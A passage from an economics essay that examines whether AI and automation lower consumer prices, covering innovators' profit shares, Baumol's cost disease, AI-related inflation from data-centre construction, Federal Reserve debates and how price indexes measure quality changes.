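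To see how 7% becomes 2.2%, suppose an invention permanently lowers the cost of a product by $1 a unit. The innovator keeps 7 cents of this in the first year, 5.6 cents in the second and 4.5 cents in the third. After ten years it keeps less than a cent, and buyers get the rest of the dollar every year from then on. Adding up both streams, with later years counting for less, gives

innovator's share = first-year share × d ÷ (d + erosion rate)

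where d is the rate at which one discounts future gains, minus the growth rate of the market. If d is 9%, the innovator's share is 7% × 9 ÷ 29, or 2.2%. If d is 5%, it is 1.4%, because the later years, when buyers get nearly everything, count for more.

The result depends on two estimates from a period that ended in 2001, and later research on markups casts doubt on them. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimate in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that the average markup of listed US firms rose from 21% over marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Average profits rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. Most of the change came from firms that already had high markups, while the typical firm's markup hardly changed.

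Nordhaus's model can be used to ask what it would take for innovation to produce profits that large. If innovation lowers costs by 1.5% a year, profits from innovation settle at about

first-year share × 1.5% ÷ erosion rate

of sales. The table applies both formulas to a few combinations, with d at 9%.

| Innovators' share in the first year | Yearly erosion of that profit | Innovators' share of the whole gain | Profits from innovation, as a share of sales |
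|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% | 9% |

Nordhaus's figures imply profits from innovation of only about half a percent of sales. For innovation to account for profits of 8%, innovators would have to keep far more of the gain at first and keep it for much longer, as in the bottom row. Even then, about four-fifths of the gain would go to others. So the 2.2% may well be out of date, but even if it is far off, most of the gain from innovation still goes to people other than the innovators.

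The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because some of the increase in profits may have other causes, such as mergers. The increase in markups is also disputed. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger counted as variable costs only what firms report as the direct cost of their products. James Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, added marketing and management costs and found that markups had risen only modestly. Automation makes markups harder to interpret, because a firm that replaces hourly workers with machines and software spends less on each extra unit and more up front. Its price may then be far above the cost of one more unit without the firm being any more profitable.

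Nordhaus's estimate covers every kind of innovation, including new drugs and better seeds, so it may not hold for automation in particular. It also treats everyone outside the innovating firms as a single group, so it can't show whether displaced workers gained.

### Recent evidence from American industries

The same pattern appears in more recent data on producer prices, the prices firms receive for what they make. *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that producer price inflation has declined, relative to other industries, in industries with unusually strong productivity growth. This strong growth has sometimes coincided with new technologies. Inflation can decline in this way without prices falling. Part of the relationship may come from measurement error, because if an industry's price index is too low, its measured productivity is too high.

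In *How Much Did Labor Productivity Gains Offset the Inflationary Impact*, the Boston Fed economists Andrade, Barbiero and Silva (2026) estimated how much productivity held down US inflation in 2025, when tariffs were pushing it up. The average tariff that importers actually paid rose from about 2.5% to about 10%. The economists traced the cost of the tariffs through supply chains, so that a tariff on steel also raised the cost of cars. They also traced the effects of changes in labour productivity in 63 industries, 37 of which improved. The biggest gains were in data processing (16.6%) and motor vehicles (11.8%). The table shows their estimates for core inflation.

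| Source | Contribution to core inflation in 2025, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wage growth | +1.9 |
| Tariffs | +1.4 |
| Labour productivity | −0.9 |
| Unexplained | +0.6 |
| Actual core inflation | about 3 |

By this reckoning, higher productivity cancelled about two-thirds of the effect of the tariffs.

The 0.9-point figure, however, is calculated from costs. Andrade and colleagues assume that when firms' costs change, their prices change by the same percentage, which is the premise in question here. If firms passed on only half of the change, productivity would have lowered inflation by about 0.45 points. If they keep their dollar margins constant, as Sangani found for petrol and food, prices would also change by a smaller percentage than costs.

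Some evidence suggests that firms kept some of the gain. In the industries with the largest cost increases from tariffs, output stayed about the same while hours worked and labour's share of value added fell. Andrade and colleagues say the money this freed may have gone to other inputs or possibly to higher markups. They stress that their evidence is not causal. These industries may already have been shedding workers, or the tariffs may have driven out the least productive firms. Firms may also have bought labour-saving equipment, whose cost would offset part of the saving.

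Research on the 2025 tariffs gives another reason to doubt that firms fully pass on their savings. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, estimate that about 26% of the tariff increase reached consumer prices, relative to less exposed goods. This doesn't mean that firms absorbed the other 74%, because a tariff applies to the price at the border, which is only part of what a shopper pays. They also found that US producers raised their markups as competing imports became more expensive. Competition forces firms to pass on their savings, and in 2025 the tariffs weakened it in the same industries where productivity was growing fastest.

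## Why some prices fall while others rise

Automation also pushes some prices up. In the first example economy, with the price level held steady, a haircut went from $10 to $13.33 although barbers worked just as before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after the American economist William Baumol, who set out the theory in 1967. According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, Baumol divided the economy into a "progressive" sector, roughly manufacturing, where output per hour of work grows quickly, and a "non-progressive" sector, roughly services, where it grows slowly. He assumed that wages grow at the same rate in both.

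### A factory and a string quartet

Suppose a factory worker makes one radio an hour, and four musicians give a one-hour concert (ignoring rehearsals). Everyone earns $20 an hour and labour is the only cost. A radio then costs $20 and a concert $80, so a concert costs as much as four radios.

Now the factory's productivity doubles, and competition for workers raises its wage to $40. A radio still costs $20. The quartet must also pay $40 or its players will leave for the factory, so the concert costs $160, or eight radios. The concert's price relative to radios has doubled, though the same four people play the same piece. As with cloth and haircuts, it would also have doubled if wages had not changed.

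The general rule follows from dividing one price by the other. The price of each product is the wage divided by output per hour of work, so the wage cancels:

price of a concert ÷ price of a radio = radios per hour of work ÷ concerts per hour of work

An industry's relative price therefore falls as its relative productivity rises. If labour productivity grows by 3% a year in factories and not at all in concert halls, the price of a concert relative to factory goods doubles about every 23 years. When industries use several inputs, the same rule holds for total factor productivity (TFP) instead of labour productivity, as long as input prices grow equally fast in both industries, both divide their spending among inputs in similar proportions, and markups stay the same.

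### Why each price cut is worth less than the last

Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, including $10,000 on one product. If the product's price falls by 90% and the household buys the same quantity, it spends $1,000 on the product and has $9,000 for other things. The product's share of its budget falls from 20% to 2%. Another 90% price cut would save the household only $900, and even making the product free would save it no more than $1,000.

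When a product gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks if people buy only a little more of it, or more exactly if the elasticity of demand is below 1. The next price cut of the same percentage is then worth less to them. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more that the product's share of spending grows, and the next cut is worth more.

The table follows the radio economy through several doublings of factory productivity, for a household that always wants four radios with each concert.

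| Doublings of factory productivity | Hours of work to buy four radios and a concert | Share of spending on radios | Real income, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 11% | 1.78 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 6% | 1.88 |

The first doubling of the factory's productivity raises real income by a third, and the fourth raises it by only 6%. Real income can never more than double, however productive the factory becomes, because the concert still takes four hours of work. Workers also move from radios to music. Half of them make radios at the start, but after four doublings 94% are musicians, so most of the economy is in the sector where productivity doesn't rise.

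### Tests on American industries

William Nordhaus, who estimated innovators' profits, also tested Baumol's theory in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006; journal version 2008), using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow technological progress clearly had rising relative prices, and their relative real output fell. Outside manufacturing, industries with fast progress tended to add hours and jobs more slowly.

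The price result matters for the second premise because prices in the fast-improving industries would not have fallen relative to those in other industries if firms had permanently kept their cost savings. The errors in price indexes described earlier could also distort this comparison, but they would have to be large and last half a century to produce the whole pattern.

Nordhaus also found that the growing share of industries with slow productivity growth tended to lower overall productivity growth. If productivity grows by 3% a year in half of the economy and not at all in the other half, overall growth is 1.5%. If the fast-growing half shrinks to a fifth of the economy, overall growth falls to 0.6%, even though no industry has slowed down.

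### American prices since the 1980s

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for October. The last column gives each category's weight in the index, roughly its share of consumer spending.

| Category | Price rise since 1982–84 | Price compared with the average of all items | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care services | 557% | 95% higher | 6.8% |
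| Shelter | 333% | 28% higher | 35.2% |
| Food | 252% | 4% higher | 13.4% |
| All items | 238% | | 100% |
| Clothing and shoes | 38% | 59% lower | 2.5% |
| Durable goods, such as cars and furniture | 24% | 63% lower | 10.5% |

The bureau's education data begin in December 1997. Since then, the price of education has risen to 3.3 times its starting level, while communication, mostly phone and internet service and the devices people use for it, has become 26% cheaper. The gap is wider at the extremes. College tuition has more than tripled since 1997, while the price of televisions has fallen by 98%, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*.

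Televisions now make up about 0.1% of spending. If they became free, a household that spends $50,000 a year would save about $54. A 10% fall in the cost of shelter would be worth about $1,760 to the same household, although for homeowners most of this is rent they in effect pay to themselves.

These figures probably overstate the gap in price changes between goods and services. When televisions improve but their price stays the same, statisticians record a price drop, so the 98% fall partly reflects bigger and sharper screens. They don't adjust the prices of some services for quality. Our World in Data's *Price changes in consumer goods and services in the United States* gives medical care as an example, and notes that some treatments have become cheaper once quality is taken into account.

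### Other reasons why prices rise and fall

Cost disease can explain only a limited rise in prices. If a service never becomes more productive and its markup stays the same, its price rises about as fast as the pay of the people who provide it. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026), which uses the same official data, reports that hospital prices rose 275% between 2000 and September 2025, against 92% for all items. Hospital prices therefore rose more than 2.5% a year faster than the average. For cost disease alone to explain this, the real pay of hospital staff would have had to grow that fast for 25 years, while the whole US economy grew only about 2% a year.

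Other causes must also have contributed. Hospitals now use treatments and equipment that did not exist in 2000, and a hospital with few rivals nearby can raise its markup. Automation affects these causes differently. Software that takes over a hospital's billing will cut its costs, but a hospital that faces little competition may keep much of the saving, like the monopolist in the earlier table.

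The price of a home includes the price of land, which nobody produces and machines cannot make cheaper. Where planning rules limit the number of homes, the price of a home depends mainly on what buyers will pay, so robots that halved the cost of building would mostly raise the price of land.

Some prices have also fallen for reasons other than automation. An older Visual Capitalist article notes that many of the goods that became cheaper were easy to outsource. Much clothing, for example, now comes from countries where wages are low and sewing is still largely manual, so its price fell without much automation of the sewing. Baumol's rule assumes a common wage, which a barber in Ohio and a garment worker in Bangladesh don't share.

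### Whether people can still afford the services

"Disease" is a misleading name because, as Baumol himself stressed, society as a whole can afford more of everything, including the products that become more expensive. After the factory's productivity doubles, a radio takes half an hour of work to buy instead of an hour. A concert still takes four hours, since its price and the wage have both doubled. Economists call the hours of work needed to buy a product its time price. Nobody has to give up a concert to pay for the cheaper radios. Soft Machines' *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease* shows with two sectors that people can use part of what they save on goods to buy more services and still end up with more goods.

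This is true on average, but the price of a service follows the typical wage, and some wages lag behind. Suppose a worker still earns $20 an hour when the typical wage has reached $40. This worker can still buy a radio with an hour's work, but a concert ticket now takes eight hours of work instead of four. Child care and nursing would also become harder to afford.

Governments face a milder version of this problem. A city that keeps the same number of teachers and police officers per resident has to raise their pay as other wages rise, while much of what residents buy for themselves gets cheaper. Residents can afford the higher cost, but they have to agree to pay a growing share of their spending in taxes. Baumol's 1967 paper on the problem is subtitled "The Anatomy of Urban Crisis".

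### Whether scarce tasks will limit the gain from AI

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the tasks within production. They call tasks "weak links" when all are essential and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

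Their production function has a simple form when there are two equally important tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them (the ease with which one can replace the other) is one half:

total output = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ output of task A + 1 ÷ output of task B)

If each task yields 10 units, total output is 5. If a computer raises task A to 100 units, total output rises to 9.1. Even an unlimited amount of task A would only double total output, to 10. In general, an unlimited amount of a task that accounts for a share s of the value of output raises the total by s ÷ (1 − s), if nothing else changes. For a task with a share of 2%, that is about 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a real example from Jones. A computer on a desk today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person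 using it is not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti think automation has produced most past productivity growth. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine once the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of all economic growth to automation.

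This is far more than Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of at most 1.3% over 36 years. Much of the difference arises because Jones and Tonetti credit automation with the later improvement of machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to other technologies. The 87% is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in which year. They call this step a "heroic measurement" and warn that their numbers are preliminary.

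They then use the model to project the future, with AI automating research as well as production. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Income in a real economy can't become infinite, but the date shows how long the last few human tasks hold back growth even in this extreme case. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example of such a task. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

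Critics of the projections mostly accept the arithmetic. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post, notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint on growth.

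The dispute is therefore mainly about how soon AI can do the tasks still left to people. History is a weak guide to this, because even the faster scenario bases its pace on one industry's past. A service can also suddenly stop lagging in productivity. A listener who is happy with a recording can now hear a string quartet for almost nothing, and only live concerts still cost what they used to. AI could make legal opinions and maths lessons cheaper in a similar way. Where customers want a human being, or the law requires one, prices will keep rising with wages.

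Going by the weights in the American price index, a household could buy what it buys now 1.6 times over if every physical good became free and services stayed at their current prices. If every service except shelter also became free, it could do so 2.8 times over. Many households would then want better homes, and where land or building rules limit the supply, they would bid up rents, so part of the gain would go to landowners.

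## What artificial intelligence has done to prices

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that there are two ways to give people a good life, higher earnings and lower prices, and that lower prices have the advantage of making everyone richer. His example was the computer chip, which has become about twice as powerful at the same price every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. He expected technology to lower other prices too, and thought redistributing wealth would not be enough if housing, health care and higher education kept getting more expensive.

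If every price halved every two years, the things a household now buys for $50,000 would cost about $1,560 in ten years. Altman's later essay *Three Observations* (2025) is more cautious, forecasting that many goods will "eventually" become much cheaper, while luxury goods and things in limited supply, such as land, may become much more expensive.

### The price of AI itself

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Altman says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He adds that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That works out to nearly thirtyfold a year, much faster than the tenfold rate he gives.

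Better algorithms explain part of the fall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times more efficient each year. The rest of a tenfold fall would have to come from something else, such as cheaper computing or thinner profit margins.

Total spending on AI has risen anyway. A firm that uses fifty times as many tokens at a tenth of the price has a bill five times as large. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Customers tend to want the newest models, so few get the full saving on last year's level of performance. Many people use AI tools for free, and spending figures don't include that benefit.

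Some households have paid more because of AI. Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 subscription in January 2025, for the first time since launching it in 2013, and said the reason was the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. *AI加剧美国通胀？* ("Is AI worsening US inflation?"), a 2026 article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports this increase and cites British statistics showing that software prices rose a record 20% in one quarter in early 2025.

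The falling price of AI soon has little effect on the cost of products made with its help. As with the free machine in the earlier example, the saving is limited by how much of the work AI takes over. If AI already does $15 worth of the work on a tax return for $1, a tenfold drop in its price saves only another 90 cents.

### Prices in industries that use AI

Researchers have compared price growth in industries that use AI a lot with price growth elsewhere, and they disagree about whether AI speeds it up or slows it down. Highfill and Samuels ranked 61 American private-sector industries by how much AI businesses reported using in Census Bureau surveys, then compared 2022 and 2023 with the years before. The top quarter contains 11 industries.

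| | Yearly price growth before 2022 | Yearly price growth in 2022 and 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 industries with the heaviest AI use | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| 50 other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

Price growth sped up among the heaviest AI users, but by 2.3 points less than elsewhere (95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.4 points).

Nearly all of the gap in price growth between heavy AI users and other industries comes from a difference in total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Highfill and Samuels emphasise that labour and materials added less to price growth in the heavy users, by 1.1 and 0.2 points a year. But by their estimates capital and services added more, by 1.0 and 0.2 points, so input prices account for almost none of the gap. The averages they report imply that TFP growth rose from about 0.8% to 2.0% a year in the heavy users and fell from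 about 0.5% to −0.4% in the others. About two-fifths of the productivity gap therefore comes from a decline in industries that used less AI, which AI is unlikely to have caused.

The more likely cause of that decline is the disruption that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Materials and energy made up about 28% of the value of output in the other industries and only 6% in the heavy AI users. A factory that waits for parts produces less with the same staff, and a firm with scarce goods to sell can raise its prices. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so most of the two years predates the wide use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Highfill and Samuels also ranked industries by AI use in 2018 and found a similar gap of 2.4 points, which could mean that early adopters gained or that these industries differ in other ways. They do not claim that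 AI caused the gap. In a companion paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), they found that AI use goes with higher productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed the timing.

The capital estimate is not statistically significant, but it suggests that owners may have kept some of the gain, because the accounts count profit as part of the price of capital. Labour's share of the value of output also fell by about one percentage point a year among the heavy AI users, relative to the others.

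In *Artificial intelligence and inflation in the EU* (2025), Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski compared industries in 24 European Union countries and found slower price growth where more firms used AI. They used official data on the share of firms that used AI in 2024. According to Swedroe's *AI and Inflation* (2026), each additional 10 percentage points of firms using AI was associated with producer price inflation 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower. The link was strongest in services and absent where few firms used AI.

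The share of firms using AI ranges from under 5% in some Eastern European service industries to over 40% in advanced manufacturing in Western and Northern Europe. Taken literally, the estimate implies a difference of 1 to 2 points of inflation a year between these extremes, a large effect for a technology that many firms had only just started using. Wages have also grown faster in much of Eastern Europe than in the West, which raises service prices there whether or not firms use AI.

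*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of Italian firms, found that those using AI expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did. The AI users' productivity and profitability also rose, so they may be planning to share the gain with their customers.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. Abo-Zaid ranked industries by how much of their work consists of analysis, information processing and reasoning, which AI might be able to do. After late 2022, producer price inflation was about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year higher in industries with more of this work.

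The American studies measure different things. An industry can have many tasks that AI could do and still use little AI, and Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The studies also cover different years, which could produce both results even if AI had no effect on prices. Suppose prices in an invented economy grew as follows.

| Yearly price growth | Up to 2021 | 2022 | 2023 onwards |
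|---|---|---|---|
| Office industries, which use AI and are exposed to it | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Factories and farms | 2% | 9% | 3% |

Price growth was 2 points higher in offices and 4 points higher in factories and farms in 2022 and 2023 than in earlier years, so AI seems to lower price growth by 2 points. Comparing 2023 onwards with the years up to 2021 instead gives rises of 2 points in offices and 1 point in factories and farms, so AI seems to raise price growth by 1 point. Both results come from the 2022 shock to factories and farms and its end a year later. Actual prices followed a roughly similar pattern, with goods prices surging and then levelling off while services inflation faded more slowly.

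Abo-Zaid also estimated AI's effect on overall inflation, using an index of AI patents, investment, capital and data-centre activity. On average, AI added about 0.2 percentage points to annual inflation between 2007 and 2025. Replacing the index with a measure of the services of AI capital raises the estimate to nearly 1 point. That would be around two-fifths of all US inflation in the period, and few firms used AI for most of those years, so the estimate probably includes price rises that had other causes. AI patents had no significant effect. The index also combines the use of AI with the construction it requires, and construction can raise prices even if use lowers them.

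### What building data centres does to prices

The AI boom is diverting resources from other uses, much as Ricardo's capitalist did when he had half his workers spend a year building a machine instead of producing food. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, need chips, electricity, steel and construction workers that other industries also want. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were due to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Minneapolis Fed, reports that the five largest investors could spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027. All private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion.

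Data centres' demand for memory chips has raised the prices of consumer electronics. Chip factories take years to build, so when data centres order more memory, the price rises until some other buyers give up. Economists at JPMorgan Chase estimated that some memory chips would cost up to five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024. Phones, laptops and game consoles all need memory, and because every maker's costs rose at about the same time, none had to fear being undercut. In June, Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15% to 25%. One MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999.

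Electricity is similar. Data centres used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity supply in 2023, according to the Richmond Fed, and new power stations also take years to build. Data centres may also affect the supply of homes. Horwich reports that private investment has stayed at about the same share of the US economy since 2018 because housing investment has fallen. High interest rates are one reason for that fall, but data centres also push up the cost of building materials and may attract funds that would otherwise have gone into housing.

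Prices of computers and related equipment rose nearly 6% in the three months to October 2026, an annualized rate of 25% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace*, 2026). Electricity prices rose 0.9% in October alone, and smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Consumer prices overall rose 0.4% that month. There is no 12-month figure for October because the 2025 government shutdown left no data to compare it with (CBS News, *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows*, 2026). In September, consumer prices were 3.7% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026).

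Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, estimate how much of this inflation comes from AI. They look at video and computing equipment, which faces few tariffs and makes up 2.4% of the core index of consumer spending. Prices in this category rose 12.2% in the year to July 2026, whereas they fell 6.5% a year between 2015 and 2019. This 18.7-point swing adds about 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, at least as much as tariffs do. About a third of that comes from the end of the usual price declines, and the rest from price increases.

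Other estimates range more widely. Wallstreetcn reports that Megan Peters, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has estimated AI's effect on prices through memory chips, software and electricity. *US Inflation Crosscurrents*, by TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, gives the highest figure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Percentage points added to US inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Abo-Zaid | All AI activity, average for 2007 to 2025 | 0.2 |
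| Goldman Sachs | Memory chips, software and electricity, mid-2026 | Just over 0.2, rising to 0.5 by the end of the year |
| Mehrotra and Waugh | Video and computing equipment, year to July 2026 | 0.4 |
| TD Economics | Consumer electronics and software, 2026 so far | 0.7 to 0.8 |

All of these are small next to inflation of more than 3%. A household that spends $50,000 a year in the proportions of the core index would pay about $150 more for the same video and computing equipment than a year earlier. This extra cost comes from building the machines, so it shows little about how much they will save once they are running. It should shrink if chip and power supplies catch up.

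### Software and pricing

Software is the most obvious place to look for savings from AI, because programmers were among the first to use it heavily. Yet Horwich reports that software prices, which used to fall, have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived. Part of the reason is that the American consumer category for software includes blank storage such as flash drives, which accounted for perhaps a quarter of the category's price rise between November 2025 and March 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis decided to remove blank storage from the category, starting with August 2026 data.

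The rest of the increase is less surprising because AI that makes code cheaper to write barely changes the cost of selling software to one more customer, which is what guides a firm's price. Most of the cost of writing a program comes up front, and an extra sale requires no new code. Cheaper programming would lower prices if it let new rivals enter the market, but that takes time. Meanwhile, AI features raise the cost of serving each customer because every request uses computing power.

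AI may also help sellers keep more of any saving. Horwich quotes a European Central Bank official who warns that AI makes it easier to charge each customer a different price, and that pricing algorithms learn to set prices above competitive levels. Sellers could then keep the consumer surplus that a price cut would have created. Abo-Zaid cites research based on job advertisements, which found that sales and markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing tools. This is weak evidence that the tools raised markups, because fast-growing firms may be more likely to buy them.

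### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

Fed officials disagree about what AI's effect on prices means for interest rates. If AI were to lower inflation as much as Warsh, the chair, had predicted, the Fed might be able to cut rates.

Many Fed officials are more worried about the current shortages. Central banks usually ignore a one-off price rise, such as one from a tariff, because inflation falls back once the rise is over. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, has said that the Fed should not ignore AI demand if it keeps straining supply and pushing up inflation, according to Wallstreetcn. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed made a similar point in *SF Fed president* (Brown and Irwin, 2026), saying that demand could spread beyond the most advanced chips before supply catches up. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that officials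 increasingly see the boom as a lasting source of inflation, and names Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed and Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed among those weighing the pressure on prices.

A second disagreement is about gains that have not arrived yet. Musalem argued, as described earlier, that people who expect higher incomes spend more now, which can raise inflation before the economy can produce more. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues found the same effect in a model of many industries in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*. In their model, inflation falls at first if nobody expects AI's productivity gains, but rises immediately if everybody fully expects them.

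Two Minneapolis Fed economists whom Horwich interviewed, Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano, doubt that many households plan this way, since few people connect a richer economy with their own future pay. They think expectations affect spending mainly through the stock market. American share prices rose about 80% between November 2022 and July 2026, led by technology companies. McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth, so the rise adds spending worth 0.5% to 1% of the economy's output each year. Most of this spending comes from rich households, because the wealthiest tenth own almost 90% of the shares.

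Even if AI lowers inflation, interest rates should not necessarily be lower. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more, and that their extra demand for funds would raise interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). This is a stronger objection to Warsh's original view than the chip shortage, because it would still apply after the shortage ends.

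Warsh has become more cautious. In August he said "we're just not seeing enough cooling across the broader categories" of prices. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reports that in October he called AI a "shock" whose path might be "very bumpy" and promised to contain inflation. On 16 November he told a conference on AI and productivity that faster innovation could keep growth well above its long-run average, but warned of job losses and a fall in share prices. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues had just signalled support for further interest rate increases, possibly at the December meeting.

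Raising interest rates may not do much about these price rises, as the headline of Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) suggests. Higher rates don't produce more memory chips, and companies that expect very large profits from AI will probably keep building. Home builders are more sensitive to borrowing costs, so higher rates could reduce the supply of housing and leave most of the data-centre boom in place. The case for raising rates anyway is that several years of rising prices could lead people to expect more inflation, which workers and firms would then build into wages and prices.

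How soon Warsh's original forecast could come true depends on productivity, and there is little sign yet that AI has raised it. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. A San Francisco Fed measure, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, has been falling since 2024. McKay also points out that AI's early gains do little to relieve the shortages, because faster office work and programming don't make it much easier to build a data centre.

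## Price indexes, better products and new products

According to premise 3, lower prices raise real income, but whether they do depends on the price index used to calculate real income. If an index overstates the rise in prices, it understates how much better off people have become. Many economists think the official indexes overstate the rise, mainly because new technology changes products as well as their prices.

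### How a price index works

The Consumer Price Index (CPI), the main American index, tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households to learn what they buy, then follows the prices of those items in a sample of shops. Households with different incomes buy different things, so a single basket can't represent them all.

The result also depends on when people bought the basket. In the cloth and haircut economy, a machine halves the price of cloth to $5, while a haircut stays at $10 and the daily wage at $100. Suppose people used to buy five yards and five haircuts a day, and now buy ten yards and five haircuts.

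| | Old basket (5 yards, 5 haircuts) | New basket (10 yards, 5 haircuts) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at old prices | $100 | $150 |
| Cost at new prices | $75 | $100 |
| Fall in prices | 25% | 33% |
| Rise in real income | 33% | 50% |

Using the old basket gives the rise of a third reported earlier. This understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to the product that got cheaper. Using the new basket overstates the gain because it values all ten yards at the old price of $10, even though people bought the last five only after the price fell to $5.

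Economists want a cost-of-living index, which compares the least a person would have to spend to be equally well off at the old and new prices. Someone who always spends half their money on each product would need $70.71 a day at the new prices to be as well off as before. Their cost of living has fallen by 29%, so a wage of $100 makes them 41% better off. Calculating the index exactly requires knowing people's preferences, but a good approximation, recommended by the economist Irving Fisher in 1922, is the square root of the product of the two basket indexes. Here that gives √(0.75 × 0.667) = 0.707, which happens to match exactly.

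The choice of basket can have a large effect on measured inflation. In an example from the Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), the price of beef rises 60% and the price of chicken falls 20%, so people switch to chicken. Measured inflation is 20% with the old basket and 3% with the new one.

To allow for this kind of switching, the bureau now combines prices within a category, such as varieties of apple, using a geometric mean. This assumes that people spend a constant share of their money on each variety, so they buy less of one when its price rises. According to estimates cited in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, the change lowers measured inflation by a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

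Switching between shops is harder for a price index to capture. If shoppers leave a corner shop that charges $5 for a box of cereal for a discount store that charges $4, they save a dollar. The Boskin Commission explained that the bureau's method assumed the dollar difference reflected the discount store's worse service or less convenient location, so the index did not fall.

### Better products

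When an item disappears from a shop, the bureau's staff choose a replacement and judge whether the two are comparable. Suppose they replace a 50-inch television that cost $500 with a 55-inch one at $520. If they treat the two as the same product, they record a price rise of 4%. If they don't, they have two main options.

The first is imputation, which assumes that the television's price changed as much as the prices of similar items that stayed on sale. If other televisions became 2% cheaper that month, the staff record a 2% fall and treat the rest of the price difference as a change in quality. The second is hedonic adjustment, in which statisticians use the prices of many models to estimate how much each feature adds. If five more inches usually add $60, the new set would cost $460 without them, so the staff record a fall of 8%.

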